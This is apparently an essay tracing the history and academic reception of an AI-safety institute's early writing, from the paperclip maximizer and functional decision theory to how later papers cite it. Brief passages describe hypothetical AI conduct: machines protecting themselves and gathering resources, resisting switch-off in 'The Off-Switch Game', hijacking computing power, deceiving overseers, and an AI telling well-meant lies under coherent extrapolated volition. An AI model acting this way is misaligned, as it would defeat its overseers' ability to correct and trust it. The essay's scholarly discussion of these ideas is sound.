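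The gap of nearly five months is weak evidence of who thought of the example first. Authors usually write conference papers months before they present them, so Bostrom may have finished his before March. Yudkowsky mentioned the example in passing, without explaining it, as if he expected some readers to recognise it. He may have used it before, heard it from Bostrom, or simply thought it needed no explanation. In another message, apparently from February 2004, he wrote just as casually of "making lots of paperclips" on SL4, a mailing list he had founded.

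In 2018 the podcaster Sam Harris asked Yudkowsky whether the paperclip idea came from Bostrom. Yudkowsky answered, "As far as I know, it's me", but added that it could still be Bostrom. Someone had searched the archives of one mailing list for him, and he said that if the idea began there, he was the first to mention paperclips.

Yudkowsky also remembered a more detailed first version, which MIRI transcribed. Someone had argued that people should not stand in the way of machines smarter than themselves, because whatever those machines created would be worthwhile. Yudkowsky replied that an AI might end up with a random goal nobody had chosen, and that the best way to satisfy it might be to make tiny molecular shapes that happened to look like paperclips. He complained that people had turned this into a story about a paperclip factory whose AI takes over the universe.

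The March 2003 message does not mention molecular shapes. In 2023 Yudkowsky offered $200 to anyone who could find the earlier message he remembered, and there is no sign that anyone has. He may be right that it existed, but a memory of something at least 15 years old is weak evidence of who had the idea first.

The community's own reference page has credited the paperclip maximizer to different people over time. An older version, LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, reads "First described by Bostrom (2003)". The edit history on the Alignment Forum shows that an editor changed this to say that the idea came up in conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky in about 2003, and that a later edit credited the first mention to Yudkowsky alone. By April 2023 the page had become LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*. It still quotes Bostrom's phrase about turning the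 Earth and space into paperclip factories, but the sentence doesn't name him.

The editors also separated two lessons. In one, people give an AI the wrong goal. In the other, they try to give it a good goal, but the process that builds the AI leaves it with a different one. The editors take the second to be Yudkowsky's original point and the first to be a common misreading. This distinction is useful but doesn't help much to settle the origin. Bostrom wrote only that his machine's programmers had made a mistake in designing its goals, not that anyone told it to make paperclips, and such a mistake fits either lesson.

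Both texts use paperclips as their example of a pointless object, though buttons or teaspoons would have worked as well. Two men who knew each other's work are unlikely to have picked paperclips independently within a few months, so one probably got the example from the other, in writing or in conversation. It is not known which of them had it first. Bostrom may have used it without credit, but this is unproven.

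### Timeless and updateless decision theory

Yudkowsky's work on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, started from a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A very reliable predictor puts two boxes in front of you. One is transparent and contains $1,000, and the other is closed. The predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. Nothing you do now can change what is in the boxes.

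Under evidential decision theory, you should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000, so you should take one. Under causal decision theory, you should consider only what your act can cause. Whatever is in the closed box, you will have $1,000 more if you take both, so you should take both. Most philosophers who specialise in decision theory favour the causal answer. They accept that it leaves them poorer in this case, but say this is because the predictor has decided to reward irrational people.

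Yudkowsky did not accept this. In a long 2010 institute report, *Timeless Decision Theory*, he argued that a rational agent should not regret being rational. His solution relies on the predictor working through the same reasoning that you will use. Her model of you and your brain are then like two calculators computing 7 times 8. Unless one is broken, both will show 56. Under timeless decision theory, you choose as if you were deciding the result of the calculation everywhere it happens, including in the predictor's model. If the result is "take one box", the closed box contains $1 million.

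The same reasoning applies to two identical programs in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The programs will make the same choice, so each should cooperate.

Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, an agent picks the best policy for every situation it might meet, judged by what it believed before it learned which situation it was in. An example Vladimir Nesov posted there the same year shows the difference this makes. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she pays you $10,000, but only if she predicts that you would have given her $100 on tails. The coin comes up tails, and she asks for the $100. You now have nothing to gain by paying, but before the toss a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average, so an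 updateless agent pays.

Philosophers had already explored much of this territory. The most important precursors fall into three groups:

- **Plans and dispositions.** David Gauthier argued in 1986 that it can be rational to be disposed to cooperate with people who are similarly disposed, and to act on that disposition even when betrayal would pay. Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, from 1990, similarly tells people to keep to a plan they had good reason to adopt.
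- **Identical reasoners.** In the 1980s Douglas Hofstadter argued that people who know they reason alike should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The computer scientist Gary Drescher defended taking one box in a book from MIT Press in 2006.
- **Causal diagrams.** Wolfgang Spohn, a German philosopher, had published work in 2003 on how a causal model of a decision should represent the agent's own deliberation. In 2012 he used this approach to argue that causal decision theorists should take one box.

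A summary of *Eliezer’s Sequences and Mainstream Academia*, Muehlhauser's list of academic parallels, says Yudkowsky's theory repeats core features of earlier versions of causal decision theory, which added the agent's intentions to a causal diagram. Muehlhauser thought Yudkowsky had probably not seen this work. Spohn's 2003 work is too early to owe anything to Yudkowsky, so neither man seems to have borrowed from the other.

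Christopher Meacham's article "Binding and Its Consequences" appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2010, closer to the time of Dai's post. It considers a theory on which people should do what they would earlier have bound themselves to do, which gives much the same advice as Dai's theory. But journals publish slowly, and Meacham had very likely written the article before Dai's post appeared. Bostrom did credit Dai, listing the post in the bibliography of *Superintelligence*.

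Independent invention best explains all these similarities. This explanation warrants moderate to high confidence because the main academic precursors predate the institute's writing, and the later matches are not specific enough to suggest copying. If anyone went uncredited before 2015, it was more often the academic precursors than the institute.

Professional decision theorists took little notice of the theory until its supporters began writing for philosophy journals. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then the institute's executive director, presented a newer version in 2017 under the name functional decision theory. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher at Edinburgh, refereed their paper for a journal, which rejected it. In December 2018 he published his objections on his blog, partly to explain why the theory had trouble gaining support from academic philosophers.

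In one of Schwarz's examples, a man wonders whether to have children. He is sure that they would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, he would probably not exist. Since he would rather be miserable than not exist, following the theory means having children. Schwarz thought this absurd, because the man exists whatever he decides. Schwarz argued that Yudkowsky and Soares had confused what kind of person it is better to be with what it is rational to do in a given situation.

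The theory did better in 2020, when the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the field's most selective journals, published "Cheating Death in Damascus" by Soares and Benjamin Levinstein, a philosopher at the University of Illinois. The title refers to an older puzzle in which a man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow and has reliably predicted whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo. A causal decision theorist can't settle on a city, because as soon as he chooses one, the other looks safer. Levinstein and Soares argue that he should recognise that Death will be wherever he goes, and stay in Damascus to save the cost of the journey.

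They also acknowledged a serious gap in the theory. To apply it, an agent has to ask what would happen if a calculation had a different result, which is like asking how the world would differ if 7 times 8 were 54. There is no generally accepted way to answer such questions.

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who had published on decision theory, gave the best-known counterexample to functional decision theory in a 2019 post on LessWrong. In it, you must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will kill you if you take that box. A predictor who is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right-hand box. If she had predicted that you would take the left-hand box, she would have left it empty. Under functional decision theory,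 you should take the left-hand box even though you can see the bomb.

The theory's defenders reply that people who follow this advice almost never see a bomb. In a trillion trillion such choices, they would save $100 nearly every time and die about once. MacAskill answers that you have already seen the bomb, so it doesn't matter how the policy would have done in other cases. He also objects that the theory gives different advice depending on whether a predictor models your reasoning or relies on a trait correlated with it, though the two kinds of prediction lie on a continuum.

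MacAskill's objection is convincing about what to do once the bomb is in view. The defenders have a better case about how to design an agent before anyone knows what it will face, which was closer to the institute's original interest. The journal article shows that specialists came to regard the theory as worth publishing, although one of its two authors worked at the institute. Two of the most detailed criticisms of the theory, by professional philosophers who did not work there, appeared on a personal blog and on LessWrong, where a search of journals would miss them.

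## What scholars have made of this writing since 2015

Prominent researchers outside the institute soon read its newest reports. In January 2015, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2015) listed topics for AI researchers to study, from lawsuits over self-driving cars to the control of machines more capable than people. Stuart Russell had co-written the leading AI textbook, Daniel Dewey worked in Bostrom's group at Oxford, and Max Tegmark was a physicist at MIT. More than 8,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter supporting such research.

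### The research priorities document

Six of the document's 95 references, about 6 percent, are technical reports that the institute published in 2014. All six appear in the part on long-term research. By comparison, the institute's reports made up 1.7 percent of the bibliography of *Superintelligence*.

One of the six supports a point about machines that redesign themselves. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it has to decide whether to build a successor that works the same way. Before building the successor, it would have to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system of this kind can't prove this about itself, or about a successor that reasons just as it does. Russell and his co-authors say it is not yet clear whether anyone can get around the problem.

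They cite three more reports for open questions about reasoning and decisions. One is how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. Another is how it should allow for correlations between its behaviour and that of other agents, as in the prisoner's dilemma between identical programs. The third is how it should treat mathematical facts that it has no time to work out. For example, a program that needs a digit of pi too far along to compute might give each of the ten digits a 10 percent chance.

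The last two reports are about values. Russell and his co-authors argue that it may not be practical to write out human preferences for a powerful AI, as researchers in machine ethics hoped to do for simpler systems. They add that even a literal version of the law would be a poor guide, because legislators assume that people will interpret it flexibly. These arguments briefly answer a question that Colin Allen asked in 2012 and that Yudkowsky's chapter left unanswered, about what the institute made of recent work in machine ethics.

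Most of these are passing citations, as is usual in a list of topics, but they are accurate and each points to a specific problem. They are not entirely independent, because Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, and Bill Hibbard both gave the authors feedback.

The document cites nothing the institute published before 2014, and no blog posts. It includes the older ideas but cites other sources for them. Russell and his co-authors cite Good, Chalmers and Bostrom on the intelligence explosion, and Yampolskiy's reply to Chalmers on confining an AI. On the tendency of capable machines to protect themselves and gather resources, they cite Bostrom and a talk Omohundro gave at the 2007 Singularity Summit. The web documents in Chalmers's footnotes were easy to skip, and these three well-informed authors did not cite them.

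Yudkowsky's name doesn't appear in the January version. He co-wrote two of the papers it cites, but the reference list gives only the first author of each, followed by "et al." Russell, Dewey and Tegmark published the research priorities in AI Magazine that December. A later version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), cites the same six reports but names every author of the two papers, so a search for Yudkowsky finds his name twice.

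### The textbook's fourth edition

The third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook presented the danger of bad goals largely as the view of particular people, including Yudkowsky and Omohundro. In the introduction to the fourth edition, published in 2020, Russell and Norvig explain the problem in their own voice. A LessWrong post, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach (4th edition) on the Alignment Problem*, quotes the new introduction at length.

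Russell and Norvig use "the value alignment problem" to mean the problem of making the objective we put into a machine agree with what we really want. For example, a self-driving car whose only goal was safety would never leave the garage. They conclude that designers should build machines that pursue people's objectives while treating those objectives as uncertain, rather than machines with a fixed objective.

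"The Off-Switch Game" argues that a machine that is uncertain of its objective has a positive incentive to let people switch it off, and that a machine that is certain of its objective has none. Suppose, as an invented example, that a machine thinks a plan is equally likely to gain its owner 10 points or lose her 20. Going ahead would mean an average loss of 5 points, and doing nothing would leave her at zero. If the machine asks first, and she allows only a good plan, the average is a gain of 5. A machine that was sure the plan was good would gain nothing by asking. The argument assumes that the owner judges the plan correctly, which is doubtful if the machine is much more intelligent than she is and can influence her judgment.

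This resembles the seed AI in *Creating Friendly AI*, which starts out uncertain about what friendliness is and lets its programmers correct it. Russell very probably knew of that design, because Bostrom describes it in *Superintelligence*, which the 2015 document cites several times. But Russell had his own route to the idea through inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what someone wants by watching what they do. He wrote about it in 1998, and again in 2000 with Andrew Ng, before Yudkowsky's document appeared, so the resemblance is not good evidence of uncredited use.

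The citations to Yudkowsky and Omohundro remain, but they now share one sentence, on the concern that creating a superintelligence "might be a bad idea". That is half of Yudkowsky's view, since he also thought a well-designed one could be extremely good. Russell and Norvig add that Turing had made the same point in 1951, and on the problem of objectives they quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that we had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one we "really desire". Crediting Turing and Wiener is fair, because both wrote decades before the institute existed. But the two introductory sections now cite Yudkowsky only in passing, whereas the third edition had described his argument there, though not very accurately.

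Omohundro has more reason to complain. The new introduction describes a chess machine that might "hijack additional computing power for itself", much as his chess robot would. Russell and Norvig knew his example, having discussed it in the third edition, but they don't name him beside the new one. They do cite his paper later in the same chapter, so they credit him, though incompletely.

### Open Philanthropy's review

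In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked outside academics to read and judge the institute's work, which nobody seems to have tried before. The institute chose five recent results. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student reviewed four of them, and four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, also took part. The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive.

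All five results dated from 2015 or 2016, so the academics' opinions of them aren't direct evidence about the earlier writing. But the advisers also judged the research agenda behind the results, which the institute had set out in one of the 2014 reports that Russell and his co-authors cited. They generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI. They thought this work especially unlikely to help if researchers built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Dewey had by then moved to Open Philanthropy and spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. He had helped to recommend its topics to the whole field a year earlier, which shows that citing work in a list of priorities commits an author to little.

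Open Philanthropy was kinder about the oldest texts, crediting the institute with writing about value alignment publicly and in depth "as early as 2001", when very few other people paid the subject much attention. Given the date, it probably meant *Creating Friendly AI*, although it didn't name the text in its review. The advisers and the staff who decided on the grant broadly agreed that the institute deserved some money in recognition of this early work. That was one of several reasons for the grant of $500,000, about a third of what the institute could have used in a year.

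This is the clearest acknowledgment of the early web documents by people who had also criticised the institute in detail, but it is not an academic judgment. Holden Karnofsky, one of the three people who decided on the grant, had been reading the institute's work for years, and Christiano had collaborated with its researchers.

In its review, Open Philanthropy also said it believed the institute had written about value alignment in ways that often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, and that others were reluctant to work on it in case people associated them with the institute. If so, some scholars may have left out citations on purpose to protect their reputations. This is a plausible explanation for some of the missing citations, but nobody can say how many, because the review gives no names or examples and a scholar who did this would be unlikely to say so.

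### Surveys of the field

Three recent studies have counted papers on AI safety or related subjects, but none measured how often scholars cite the institute's early writing.

*Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines who works with whom in AI safety and AI ethics. Safety research here mostly concerns loss of control and catastrophe, and ethics research mostly concerns present harms such as bias. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1 percent of the links between co-authors joined people in the same category, and they call the field "deeply insular". This may be a little strong, because 51 percent of the authors in their network had used terms from both sides. They also report that the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of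 the shortest paths between the two groups. But the figure was still 52.9 percent after they shuffled the labels at random, so most of it has little to do with the division between safety and ethics.

A critic complained in 2014 that the institute and Bostrom's group formed an "echo chamber" of mutual citation. Roytburg and Miller's results don't test this. They studied co-authorship because they thought citations were a noisy signal, and they acknowledge that starting their data in 2020 leaves out the field's foundational work.

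They compiled 114 safety keywords to search for from recent surveys of the field, including "oracle AI", "tool AI" and "corrigibility". Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had written about oracles in 2012, Karnofsky had contrasted tools with agents when he criticized the institute that year, and "Corrigibility" (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off) was the title of a paper by the institute's staff and Armstrong. Scholars can now learn these terms from a survey and use them without reading or citing the original arguments.

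In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,770 on AI ethics. They looked for safety papers on the websites of 35 laboratories and other groups, including the institute, so the sample may include some of its technical reports. They left out blog posts, which usually lack the author and date information such a study needs, though they knew that safety researchers often discuss new work on LessWrong. They analysed only titles and abstracts, so their results cover the papers' topics but not their citations.

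The third study, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), excludes the early texts by date. It reviews work on value alignment, starting from four well-known papers. The review collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite at least one of the four, and kept the 94 that were really about values. A 2014 paper that discussed coherent extrapolated volition could not have been included, and a 2018 paper that discussed it could have been included only if it also cited one of the four.

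These choices were reasonable for studying the field as it is now, but they mean that the best available data do not cover the institute's first 14 years.

### The early texts as evidence about a community

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors describe the community that produced this writing as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They date it to the early 2000s and study four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

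They begin with an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In the evenings she reads safety research posted online. Citation counts miss this kind of influence, because someone like her could spend years applying ideas from LessWrong without writing a paper that cites them.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres (2024) are much more hostile. Their article in the journal First Monday uses the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. At least three of these are directly connected to the institute's history. The institute took its first name from the singularity, Yudkowsky posted on the Extropians' mailing list, and "rationalism" here means the community that grew up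 around LessWrong.

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's own research institute, presents the article as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the effort to build AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They think the movement's racism, sexism and other prejudices are still widespread among people trying to build AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to avoid being held to account. They urge researchers to work on well-defined tasks instead. Globaia's summary of the article adds that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies, and that not everyone associated with the ideologies believes all their claims.

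Gebru and Torres give reasons for their dismissal, but an account of where an idea came from can only help to explain why people found it attractive. It can't show that the idea is false. Yudkowsky's argument that a capable machine may have bad goals would be just as strong or weak if someone with quite different politics had made it. The history also fits the institute better in 2001, when its stated purpose was to create a self-improving AI, than it does now. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes the institute as saying that the only reasonable response to the risk of extinction is "to stop AI development altogether" until someone has solved the alignment problem. Gebru, Torres and the institute would all say that companies should not be building AGI today.

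### How papers cite the early writing now

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three meanings of "alignment" in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a paper at a leading machine learning conference. An aligned AI may be one that reliably does its task, does not make society worse, or will not try to take over. They trace the third meaning to Turing and Good, and its more recent development to Yudkowsky's work at the institute (his 2004 document on coherent extrapolated volition and his 2008 Oxford chapter), followed by Bostrom and Russell.

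They also cite the institute's 2014 research agenda as one of the earliest uses of the term, and Yudkowsky's 2009 blog post "Value is Fragile" on how hard it is to capture human goals.

Jha and colleagues want to show that the three meanings can conflict. Making a language model invent fewer facts helps people who worry about misinformation, but someone who fears an AI takeover may object because a more accurate model could also be better at deceiving its overseers. Jha and colleagues use the early texts as background and don't examine them closely, but they get the history right. They describe Roytburg and Miller's study less accurately, saying it found a pattern in citations when it measured co-authorship.

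Scholars still seriously discuss coherent extrapolated volition more than 20 years after Yudkowsky proposed it. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) agrees with him that an AI should aim at something better than people's present behaviour. But it objects that his proposal still makes everything depend on what humanity would want, so nobody can use it without first working that out in full. The paper suggests a "floor" of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which almost any set of goals would need. An AI following Yudkowsky's proposal would tell some well-meant lies if it decided that a wiser humanity would approve of them, whereas an AI with the floor would not.

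One advantage of the floor is that people can check parts of it today. But its authors defend honesty as a means to almost any end, and they admit that this is not guaranteed. If honesty did defeat everyone's ends, their reasoning would give the AI no reason to be honest, so they need another argument for making the rule absolute.

*Positive Alignment* (2026), on AI that helps people flourish, treats the proposal as a historical precursor. The paper summarises it fairly, then says its own approach differs by not assuming that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. Hibbard had raised much the same doubt in 2005. The contrast with Yudkowsky is less sharp than the paper suggests, because he wanted the AI to act only where people's wishes agreed. A clearer difference is that he was asking what a single superintelligence should aim for, while the paper is about many people and systems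 with different goals.

Both papers cite Bostrom's book alongside Yudkowsky's document. The book probably helped keep the proposal in circulation, because it gave philosophers a formally published account of an idea that had previously been mainly on the web.

Other papers list the early texts among their references. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) both list *Creating Friendly AI*, 20 years after Yudkowsky said he no longer held its ideas. The second paper wrongly gives San Francisco as the place of publication, as Bostrom's bibliography does. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) lists the chapter by Muehlhauser and Helm under the draft title that Bostrom also used. The authors may have copied these details from earlier lists or from old copies that are still online.

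Some recent authors look for the subject's origin outside the institute. Großmann traces the concern behind alignment to Wiener, as Russell and Norvig do, and uses the institute only as an example of people who treat alignment as a problem that can be solved once and for all. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) places the "true origin" of the extinction warning in a 1983 essay by Vernor Vinge. This is hard to accept, because Good's paper and Turing's lecture are both older, and in the quoted passage Vinge says that the world will pass beyond our understanding, not that people will die out.

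Yudkowsky's recent book may be displacing his early work in citations more than Wiener's or Vinge's writing is. He and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a commercial publisher in 2025. Roytburg and Miller write that AI safety "originates with philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky", but the only work by Yudkowsky they cite is this book, which came out more than a decade after the period they describe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) cites the book for the claim that people must solve alignment on "the first critical try". Ray Kurzweil had already reported the same warning from Yudkowsky in 2005.
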